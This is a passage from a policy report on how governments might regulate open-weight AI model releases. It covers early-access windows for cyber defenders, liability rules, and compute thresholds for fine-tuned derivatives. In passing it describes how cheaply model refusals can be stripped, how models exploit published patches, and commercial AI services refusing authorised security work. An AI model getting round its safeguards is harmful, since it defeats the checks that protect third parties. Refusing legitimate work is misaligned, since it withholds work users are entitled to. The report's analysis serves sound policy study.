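A consultation window can meet the consistency argument without a ban. Congress could require developers to show the government any open-weight model above a set level, give defenders access, and then allow publication after a fixed time. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much defenders can do in that time.

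### What defenders do with early access

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried different ways of giving defenders a head start. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to about 40 organisations, some of which joined Project Glasswing, where members share information about how they are testing it. OpenAI released one version of its advanced models with stricter guardrails and offered another with fewer safeguards to companies that applied (Axios, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). OpenAI's method depends on keeping the weights private, because anyone who downloads the stricter version can remove its guardrails. An open-weight developer therefore has to use something closer to Anthropic's method, restricting access to selected organisations until a set date.

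Giving more software companies early access lets them check their own products, but each additional user could leak the access or misuse it. When Anthropic wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A list of 50 can include the makers of the most widely used software, but not many of the hospitals and utilities that have to install the fixes.

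The number of organisations with access is a poor measure of how much safer Glasswing made anyone. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence found that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders benefit most from finding flaws, since they cannot fix a flaw they do not know about. Skill at exploitation still helps them identify which of many reported bugs an attacker could use.

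After someone finds a flaw, the software maker has to write a fix and users have to install it. AI can speed up finding flaws and perhaps writing fixes, but installation depends on the people who run the computers. A fix also helps attackers, who can compare the new version of a program with the old one to see where the flaw was. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used fixes in this way to attack six versions of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users.

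An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of the window matters. Suppose defenders receive a model on day 0, find a flaw in a common program, and publish a fix on day 20. After that, half of the remaining vulnerable systems install the fix every h days. If the weights come out on day W, the share of systems patched by then is:

share patched = 1 − 2^(−(W − 20)/h), for W of at least 20 days

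| How quickly users install the fix | 14-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the rest every 10 days | 0% | 50% | 99% |
| Half of the rest every 30 days | 0% | 21% | 80% |
| Half of the rest every 90 days | 0% | 7% | 42% |

In the middle row, about 794,000 of a million systems running a program would still be vulnerable after 30 days, and about 198,000 after 90. Tripling the window roughly quadruples the share patched because no systems are patched in the first 20 days. With the 14-day window that some in the industry wanted, the weights would be released before the fix.

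The formula underestimates how long slow users take to update because it assumes a constant rate. Well-run organisations usually update first, and some old equipment never gets an update. Browsers that update themselves belong in the top row, and hospital devices may belong below the bottom one. The example also treats every unpatched system as equally exposed, although many have other defences.

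Giving partners access at the same time as the government can get more systems fixed before the weights are published. Executive Order 14409 instead gives the government access first. Suppose the government takes 30 days, the partners get the next 30, and the weights come out on day 60. In the middle row, 21% of systems would have the fix by then. If the partners also started on day 0, they would have all 60 days, and the figure would rise to 60% without delaying publication further. GPT-5.6's partners had only 13 days before the general launch, too little time for any fix in this example. There is some reason to let the government go first, since officials may want to know how dangerous a model is before sharing it with dozens of companies, but a few days might be enough for that.

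Early access works best against flaws that already exist when the window opens. It does less against GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, because software makers keep releasing patches and an attacker with the weights can study each one. Neither Z.ai's two-week preview for security partners nor a much longer window could have stopped people from using the model on later patches. The lasting defence is to get updates to users faster, and a window helps with that only by giving software makers a warning and a deadline.

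### Why biology is different

Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns that biological attacks could be quick to prepare while defences take years. Officials can shorten drug reviews in an emergency, but trials and manufacturing also take time. A vaccine also can't reach a billion people overnight the way an automatic software update can, so a 30-day or 90-day window would end long before such a defence was ready.

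Amodei's comparison may be too pessimistic. The companies that signed Nvidia's open letter believe wide access helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs practical skill as well as information, and OpenAI's fine-tuned version of gpt-oss still fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. Brooks adds that companies control the ingredients of weapons. These factors make an attack less likely to succeed, but they do not make a vaccine arrive sooner. They also depend on the model, and newer models may supply more of the missing skill.

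Some biological defences can change quickly. If testers find that a model is especially helpful with one family of viruses, officials could ask DNA suppliers to examine related orders more carefully, and hospitals could watch for unusual cases. The extra checks would cover only orders placed with suppliers that cooperate.

A consultation window is most useful for hacking, where defenders can use the model to find and repair weaknesses. In biology, officials mainly learn of a danger that they have little time to reduce. If the law gives them no way to seek an emergency court order, they may spend much of the window waiting for it to end. Executive Order 14409 does not provide that warning about biological dangers, because its tests cover only hacking.

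### Secrecy and the choice of partners

The administration has some reason to keep its tests secret. Hostile governments could learn from a published benchmark which skills American agencies worry about, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the whole framework is secret, including the criteria for partners. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were covered or who would get early access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October and that it was unclear even whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

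The framework's secrecy matters for open-weight developers even though it exempts them. A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the document, and Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If the administration brings open models in later, their developers will have to follow rules that larger competitors have known for months. A university or start-up would have had no chance to plan its release around the framework's thresholds.

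The government could keep the test questions classified and publish the types of capability it tests, the procedure, the deadlines and the criteria for choosing partners. Under vehicle safety and drug rules, a company can already know what it will have to demonstrate without knowing everything an official will check.

Early access also gives the chosen partners a commercial advantage. A bank that has the best model two weeks before its rivals may use it to compete with them as well as to find bugs. Joint selection is meant to let the developer and the government check each other, but they may agree too easily, with the developer favouring its largest customers and officials favouring political allies. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election and excludes its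 Democratic counterpart. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the public could not easily find out if it did, because the list of partners is secret.

Congress could reduce the problem by defining categories of partners in advance, such as makers of widely used software and operators of critical infrastructure, and letting anyone in those categories apply. Officials would have to explain any refusal and publish the list of partners when the window closed. The partners' advantage would at least be temporary, since everyone would get the same open-weight model afterward.

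A conflict of interest inside the government is harder to deal with. A flaw that a defender wants to repair can be useful to a spy, who would rather it stayed open. Gizmodo wrote in April that briefings on Mythos had reportedly covered offensive as well as defensive uses. The NSA does both kinds of work, and it also decides which models the order covers. During a consultation window, it would have access to a powerful model before most of the people it might want to hack.

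The order lets developers and the government agree on restrictions on use, but it does not itself limit the government to defensive uses. It also does not require officials who use an early-access model to find a flaw to tell the company that can fix it. They can report such flaws to the clearinghouse, and there is no public evidence that they have withheld any. A law could require them to report flaws by default within a short deadline, with any exceptions approved by someone outside the NSA. Without such a rule, developers could delay their models to give defenders time while the government kept some of the most useful findings to itself.

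## Self-certification backed by liability

Unlike a consultation window, self-certification involves officials only after the weights are published. The government publishes a standard, the developer signs a statement that its model meets the standard, and the weights can go online the same day. Officials then audit some releases and fine developers whose statements were false. Victims can sue if the statement was false or the harm was foreseeable. Because nobody delays the release, the duty protects people only if developers fear being fined or sued.

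### Cars, and the missing recall

Since the 1960s, the United States government has set car safety standards, and manufacturers have certified that their vehicles meet them. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, proposes this system as a model for AI. The author once preferred a system like drug approval, but gave it up because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that kind of approval.

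No official approves a car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars and tests them against the standards. If a model fails, or a safety defect emerges later, the manufacturer has to notify the owners and repair the cars free of charge.

Auditing would work at least as well for open-weight models, because a regulator can download the same file as everyone else. The certificate could include the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that nobody could dispute which version the developer certified.

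Recall is the part of self-certification that does not work for open-weight models. A car recall prevents further crashes after early ones reveal a defect, and the expense of repairing a million cars gives the manufacturer a reason to certify honestly. Posting corrected weights costs a developer little and does not stop people who want the faulty version from using it. Larger penalties could restore the incentive to certify honestly, but they would not prevent further harm once a defect is found.

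The standard is also harder to write than one for cars, whose brakes can be tested against a required stopping distance. Existing tests cannot prove a model safe, so its developer would instead have to certify that it ran specified tests, including worst-case fine-tuning, reported all the results, and knows of no dangerous capability missing from the report. This would make someone answerable for the report's accuracy but would not settle whether the release was wise.

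A June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, has a similar structure. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. They would also undergo outside audits, and they would face civil penalties and injunctions if they failed to comply.

### Four liability rules

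The certificate's effect on lawsuits depends on the liability rule behind it. Under negligence, the victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Developers therefore have a reason to take the precautions a court would expect, but little reason to do more. Courts often treat an industry's normal practice as evidence of what is reasonable, and open-weight developers normally publish without worst-case tests. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate for AI agents if even careful use cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, and the same doubt applies to publishing weights.

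Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes, however careful the developer was. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would apply it to frontier developers whose models cause catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove a defect. Under the full text, following industry practice would be no defence. A developer facing this rule has to consider both how carefully to test a model and whether to release it at all.

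Strict liability makes developers weigh the damages they might owe before they release a model. This is the rule's main attraction, but for open weights it is also the main drawback. A company that sells access to a closed model captures part of the benefit it creates, which can offset those damages. A developer that gives its weights away captures much less, so strict liability could stop it from publishing a model whose benefits to the public far exceed the risk.

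The other two rules reward certification. Under a presumption of fault, a court assumes that a developer that did not certify was careless, unless the developer proves otherwise. Under a safe harbour, a developer that certified truthfully is protected from some or all claims. The RISE Act, a Senate bill, is an example of a safe harbour. According to the text on congress.wiki, it would protect developers from liability for errors when professionals use an AI product to serve clients, provided that the developer publishes the product's known limitations and failure modes and keeps them up to date. A developer would lose this protection for recklessness or wilful misconduct.

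| Rule | Who has to prove what | What it encourages | Main weakness for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The victim proves carelessness | The precautions courts expect | Normal practice is weak |
| Strict liability | The victim proves that the model caused the harm | Weighing the whole risk before release | Developers who charge nothing may stop publishing |
| Presumption of fault without certification | An uncertified developer proves that it took care | Certifying | A developer with no assets can ignore it |
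| Safe harbour | The developer proves that it complied | Meeting the standard | No reason to do more than the standard requires |

A full safe harbour would be a mistake while the tests are this immature. If attackers found a better fine-tuning method after the official test was set, a developer could run the outdated test, certify the model and escape liability for a danger it knew about. Car law avoids this problem because meeting a federal safety standard does not by itself protect a manufacturer from being sued. A presumption of fault seems better suited to open weights because it rewards certification without guaranteeing immunity.

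### When damages exceed what the developer can pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that does $10 billion of damage, and that $1 million of testing and data filtering would halve that chance. The precautions reduce the expected harm from $10 million to $5 million, so they are well worth their cost to society. The developer makes a different calculation:

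expected damages = chance of the attack × the smaller of (harm, money available to pay)

The table assumes strict liability and a court that always identifies the right developer.

| Money available to pay | Expected damages without precautions | With precautions | Developer's saving | Worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | No |
| $500 million | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | No |
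| $4 billion | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million | Yes |
| $10 billion or more | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |

The precautions pay for themselves only if at least $2 billion is available for damages. A developer with $50 million would go bankrupt over a $60 million attack or a $10 billion one, so it has no more financial reason to prevent the larger one. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that, for uninsurable risks in general, harm beyond some level makes no further difference to the company's finances.

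Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. If the small developer had to carry $4 billion of cover, a premium equal to the expected payout would be $4 million without the precautions and $2 million with them. The developer would save money by spending $1 million on the precautions, provided the insurer could check that it had taken them. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance gives companies a market incentive to measure risk more accurately. They also warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that nobody can sue has nothing to insure.

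Insurance has its own problems. Policies usually need renewing and weights never expire, so a developer could cancel its cover after a year while the model was still circulating. The law could require a single payment for, say, five years of cover, by which time better open models would probably have replaced this one. More seriously, insurers have no history of such attacks to help them set a price. If none would sell the cover, the requirement would block the release, and private insurers would in effect be issuing licences.

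A bond is money that the developer deposits, or that another company guarantees, before release. It remains available if the developer goes bankrupt or dissolves. A developer worth $50 million cannot post $2 billion, but it could post $5 million to cover a fine for a false certificate.

That smaller sum may do more good than the threat of a lawsuit. Suppose auditors would detect skipped precautions half the time, and the fine is $4 million. Skipping them would then cost the developer $2 million on average and save it only $1 million. The fine works because the developer owes it for the false statement, whether or not an attack happens, and can afford it. But it enforces only the precautions written into the standard. For small developers, then, the audits and fines behind a certificate probably matter more than the damages.

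### Proving which model did the harm

A victim first has to show that an AI system was involved. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* notes that people harmed by AI may struggle to prove this, or even to recognise it. A closed developer may have logs of what the attacker asked, but someone who runs downloaded weights on a private computer can delete any such record. Even seized files may include several models, with no record of which one supplied the crucial step.

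If victims could prove the link in only one case out of ten, the wealthiest developer's saving in the example would fall from $5 million to $500,000. The precautions would then cost more than they saved, even for a company that could cover the entire loss.

Developers would also have a marginal-risk defence. In a negligence case, the victim normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. A developer could reply that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival open model and caused the same harm. When several models of similar ability are available, each developer could make that argument, and the victim might recover nothing from any of them.

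California's courts faced a related problem with DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy. Many victims could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the courts let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. For open-weight models, download counts would be a poor substitute for market share, because criminals might prefer a model with few downloads.

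Open-weight developers can also blame whoever altered the model. A second Future of Life Institute bill, based on product liability, would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" altered the model. Everybody in the field knows that users strip out refusals, so a developer would have trouble arguing that this was unforeseeable, though an unusual combination of later changes might qualify.

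Existing law is less clear. Ramakrishnan, a tort scholar, lists open-source release among the activities that mark the limits of product liability. The Institute for Law & AI warned senators in a statement that existing law would not do enough to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI and could penalise the wrong actors.

Anonymous and foreign releases weaken liability further, since a court cannot collect from someone it can't identify or reach. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate product-liability bill, includes a title on registering foreign AI developers. Registration would give victims someone to sue, but it would help little against a company with no American assets and not at all against an anonymous uploader.

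Under the same bill, businesses that use AI systems could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), such a business could seek to have the case dismissed if the developer was available and solvent. A company that built its product on weights from an unknown source could not seek dismissal on that ground. This would give legitimate businesses a reason to prefer models from developers that can pay damages, but it would not affect a criminal's choice.

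### Responsibility according to control

The dri.es essay would divide these duties among everyone who handles a model. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release, so it should answer for those. A site that hosts the weights controls what it tells users about a file's origin and which security checks it runs. A company that builds a product decides what data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users answer for deliberate misuse. The essay compares this with drink-driving law, which sets limits for drivers and, in many states, makes a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

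Placing liability on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm works well for accidents. If a company lets a model delete its database records without approval, for example, the company was best placed to prevent the loss. By the same reasoning, a practical way to enforce certification would be for hosting sites to refuse to list weights without a signed certificate, which would make anonymous releases harder to find.

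It suits deliberate attacks less well. An attacker who runs the weights at home can choose the tools and remove the safeguards without anyone's approval, so no product builder can stop them. In that case, a responsible party last had control when the developer decided to publish. The essay accepts this for catastrophic harm and would let a government block a release if publication would make such harm much easier to cause and a ban would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026, however, the author had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous.

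MacCarthy, who wants the same duties for open and closed models, places more of the burden on developers because even ordinary use of open models carries significant, foreseeable risks. The two positions are compatible if responsibility for release means responsibility for the misuse that release predictably allows.

### What Congress is considering

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable was the best guarantee of safety. But the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent. It is also unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent would be responsible. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, says current law may leave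 nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

Lori Trahan's House draft addresses that gap. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released the draft, called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. This is a form of strict liability, because developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

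The draft focuses on agents, so it fits open-weight models poorly. If a stranger downloads a model and builds an agent from it, the model's developer can argue that the agent belongs to the stranger. And someone who asks a model how to make a pathogen may not be using an agent.

A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A filter might count as a reasonable limit on a closed model, but for open weights, a court would have to decide whether a safeguard that users can remove in minutes counts. If it doesn't, developers might have to keep hacking material out of the training data or publish a weaker version.

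The Senate draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating would create a duty of care. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, Stan reports. This duty resembles negligence because it concerns the developer's conduct rather than the outcome. It would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, which Reuters identified with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Open models a few months behind might not be covered, depending on the final definition. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a broader draft with a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

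The SAFE AI Act draft relies mainly on government testing before release, so lawsuits would play a smaller part in deterrence. Its sponsors would still need to decide whether a developer whose model met the government's standards could later have to pay damages. If the developer could not, the draft would combine a licence with a safe harbour.

Liability provisions are politically fragile. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's 2025 AI safety law lost some of its liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

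### Can lawsuits deter a catastrophe?

The argument for liability is that it gives companies a reason to find and reduce risks before release, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains. It also makes use of what the developer knows. A regulator has to predict which tests will matter, whereas a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to investigate dangers no official has thought of. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is sceptical of liability but concedes that its supporters have a point, and asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks of using AI.

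Supporters mostly agree that present law is inadequate. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* criticizes it for requiring victims to prove negligence and for rarely allowing courts to award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. The paper recommends strict liability and wider use of punitive damages.

Liability is hardest to apply to the largest disasters. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable". Nobody can sue after human extinction or the collapse of the legal system, and no company or insurer could pay for a million deaths.

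The proposed remedy is to make developers pay for such risks when a smaller accident happens. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a modest accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster's expected cost is $10 million. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages to the award for the modest accident, the developer would face a 1 in 100 chance of paying that amount, which is also an expected cost of $10 million. The Institute for Law & AI argues that state courts have the power to make this change themselves and that legislatures could also enact it.

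The calculation requires a credible estimate of the risk of a disaster that has never happened, and two experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. It also requires a warning accident that a court can trace to the model and a defendant with $1 billion. A large company that runs its own agents may meet the last two conditions, but a small open-weight developer often won't meet either.

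AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to manage AI risks consistently and fairly. Courts also decide one case at a time, usually years after the event. Liability therefore seems reasonable as the main safeguard against ordinary harms, which recur often enough for companies and insurers to learn from them. For catastrophic misuse of open weights, it is better used to supplement testing before release.

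### The Manhattan Institute's trade

Congress could offer AI labs protection from antitrust law as an incentive, instead of threatening them with damages. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose this safe harbour in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published on 23 October 2026. Labs would still be exposed to ordinary lawsuits over harm.

The leading labs want to cooperate on security threats, including Chinese theft of their models and distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). Just Security reports that antitrust law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms. Under the proposal, a lab that claimed antitrust protection for this cooperation would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent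 risk evaluation.

The schedule is meant to give people who build on open weights American releases they can plan around. These releases are now voluntary and irregular, so builders often choose Qwen or DeepSeek instead. According to the proposal, Chinese models win largely on price, because any company with servers can host them and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Regular American releases would bring the same competition to models that are harder to jailbreak and not subject to Beijing's content rules.

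The evaluation has a pass mark, so it would work like a licence, but only for labs that chose to accept the deal. A developer that didn't need antitrust protection could go on publishing without any evaluation, so the proposal would mostly add safeguards at labs that are already cautious. It might even increase total risk, because companies that now keep all their models closed would start to publish some.

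The trade also assumes that the labs deserve the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. If they are right, the public would get open weights in exchange for weaker competition among the companies that build the best models.

The schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators. A lab whose model failed its evaluation shortly before a promised release would risk breaking its commitment, and might push for a lenient second evaluation. Congress could reduce that pressure by letting a lab delay the release after a failed evaluation without losing its antitrust protection, but a lab that preferred to keep its models closed would then have a reason to fail.

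## Fine-tuned versions, merged models and small releasers

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model and posts the result has also published weights. A release mandate therefore has to specify whether its waiting periods, tests and certificates apply only to original developers, such as Alibaba, which trains the Qwen models, or also to people who modify those models, such as a student who adapts Qwen to write better Welsh.

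### How people make derivatives

| Method | What the person does | New training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on new examples | From minutes to months |
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on file and leaves the original weights alone | Usually little |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them | Almost none |
| Compression | Stores the weights less precisely, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware | Little or none |
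| Distillation | Trains another model on the first one's outputs | Often a lot |

People also make derivatives of derivatives. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. One IBM model had 146 descendants over several generations. Merges were much rarer than the other methods they counted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice.

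Qwen has the most derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its summer 2026 report, with 180 to 210 more appearing every day, according to Constellation Research. Google's models had 82,506, and Llama about 32,000. Qwen's total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

These counts depend heavily on the definition. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, and the 140,000 Llama derivatives that Brooks cited in 2025 are several times Hugging Face's number. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* suggests one reason for the differences. In mid-2025, 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, but more than 200,000 repositories carried a Qwen tag. A law that applied to "derivatives" would need to specify which of these it covered.

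### Every upload, or none

A duty on every upload would be unworkable. The number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Reviewing each one for an hour would take more than 300 officials working eight hours a day, seven days a week. A 30-day wait would keep about 75,000 models in the queue at any time. Most of this effort would be wasted, since 85.6% of the models on the site have been downloaded fewer than 200 times.

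Exempting all derivatives would leave a gap. A developer might filter hazardous biology out of its training data, pass every test and publish the model. Someone else could then train the model on the missing material and release the improved version without having to report it. A developer could also exploit the exemption by testing and publishing a mediocre base model, then letting a friendly company release the fine-tuned version that customers want.

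The exemption would also cover some large American releases. In the first seven months of 2026, most open models with more than 100 billion weights released from the United States were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models. If the Chinese developer had not tested the base model, no one subject to American law would have to test it.

### Three thresholds

Legislators have mostly tried to separate important derivatives from trivial ones by the computing power that went into the modification.

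The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Under the bill, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a covered model itself if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning would then have had all of a developer's duties. Below that level, the result would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it did not cause catastrophic harm. An earlier draft set the threshold at a quarter of the base model's training compute, according to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

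Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded nearly all fine-tuned copies. Legislators presumably meant the $10 million to be part of the upper limit, and the example below assumes so.

Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies a model counts as its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for originals in the EU's "systemic risk" class, which covers the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for others. The guidelines are not binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but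 the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The original FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives text of July 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model. Its broad definition of deployment also covers posting a modified copy.

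### One base model, two derivatives

Both American thresholds apply only above 10²⁶ operations, and SB 1047 also required a training cost above $100 million. Suppose a company trains a model that slightly exceeds both figures. At the same price per operation, a start-up's fine-tune of 10²³ operations costs about $100,000. A hobbyist then merges the start-up's version with the original, using almost no computing.

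| Rule | Base model, just over 10²⁶ | Fine-tune, 10²³ | Merge, almost none |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered model | Derivative, at 1/300 of the threshold; the base developer stays responsible | Derivative; merging adds no data, so it is not "fine-tuning" |
| European one-third rule | Systemic-risk model, with full duties | At 1/333 of the threshold; no provider duties | No provider duties |
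| FRONTIER Act | Frontier model; its developer must publish a report | Frontier model, because the original run counts; unclear whether the start-up must report | The same uncertainty, for the hobbyist |

The European result depends on a late change to the threshold. The Commission's draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The start-up's fine-tune used 33 times that many, so the start-up would have counted as a provider under the draft.

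The ambiguity in the FRONTIER Act matters more, because the penalty for failing to report is up to $1 million a day. On a broad reading, the hobbyist has trained a frontier model and must publish a report on it, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. On a narrow reading, only someone who personally carried out more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. The narrow reading seems closer to the bill's purpose, but Congress should make it explicit. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to define which modifications are substantial, but that definition would settle only part of the question.

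The bill has no rule for counting the operations used to train a merged model. If someone combines two models trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each, the total is above the threshold, although neither original was. Adding the two figures would often count the same computing twice, because people usually merge models that share a base.

Distillation is harder still for all three rules. The distilled model contains none of the original's weights, so a regulator would normally count only the training of the distilled model itself, even if that model has gained many of the original's capabilities.

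### Why compute misses the danger

Developers can estimate compute before they start training, and using it as a threshold requires no judgement about what counts as dangerous. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to find large new models, but it works badly for derivatives because the most worrying changes are among those that need the least compute.

Removing the refusals from Llama 2-Chat cost under $200. At the price in the example, that buys at most 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/150,000 of SB 1047's threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss tests showed that removing refusals and adding a browser can matter more than extra training. A company that used 4 × 10²⁵ operations to teach the base model tax law in 40 languages would cross both the Californian and European thresholds, probably without helping any attacker.

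The European threshold is relative to the computing used to train the original model. A fine-tune of 10²³ operations crosses it if the original took 2 × 10²³, but not if the original took 500 times more and was probably much more capable. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. This is fair to modifiers, but it has little to do with how dangerous the modified model is. The Commission also concedes that few modifications may currently meet its criterion.

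### Putting the duty on the base model

A law can require the base model's developer to test what the model could be turned into, instead of requiring a test of each derivative. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill would have required the developer's safety plan to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. One worst-case fine-tuning test of a Qwen model could then cover thousands of models derived from it, and the company best able to pay would fund it.

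The base developer's test needs to cover modifications as extensive as those the law leaves unregulated. OpenAI's study assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. In the example, reaching the Californian threshold would cost about $30 million and reaching the European one about $33 million. A company that spent $15 million on modifying the base might therefore go well beyond what the test covered and still have no duties under either rule. Legislators could close the gap by making the modifier's own duty start at the budget assumed in the base developer's test.

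Testing the base model will not cover every merge or new training method, so some duty on modifiers is still useful. A capability trigger would apply when a modification substantially improves a listed dangerous skill. This is close to the Commission's underlying principle, but somebody has to test a derivative to know whether it meets the trigger. A less burdensome trigger would depend on what the modifier intended to do. People who train a covered model on virology or on writing exploits know that they are doing so, and could file a short notice before they publish.

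Removing refusals is a more awkward trigger because some people who want it are security defenders. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) explains that commercial AI services regularly refuse authorised security work, such as reproducing an attack on a system the tester has permission to probe. The firm says that running open weights locally is the only reliable way to do this work. These users could tolerate a notice but not a ban.

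### What hosting sites could do

Under the Commission's guidelines, the person who uploads a model is its provider, not the site that hosts it. A law could still give the site duties, such as recording each model's parent and refusing untested derivatives of a covered model.

The site is a better place to keep these records than the models' own documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have descriptions containing phrases such as "automatically generated". Licences also changed in about 15% of some 320,000 parent–child pairs, usually towards looser terms and sometimes in apparent breach of the original licence. If a mandate relied on each modifier to pass on warnings and restrictions, many would not reach later versions.

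Sites could also start from a list of covered base models and test their most capable derivatives. This would make more sense than testing the most downloaded models, because popularity is a poor guide to danger. About 44,000 models, or 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face, account for 99.2% of downloads, so testing those would cover most of what people use. But models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads where the size is known, and those with more than 100 billion for just 1%. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, the most downloaded model on the site was a detector of explicit images.

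Even then, a site's operators usually learn what a derivative can do only after people have started downloading it. If one site rejects an upload, the uploader can use another site or a file-sharing network. Platform duties would make dangerous derivatives harder for amateurs to find, but would not make them unavailable.

### What compliance would cost

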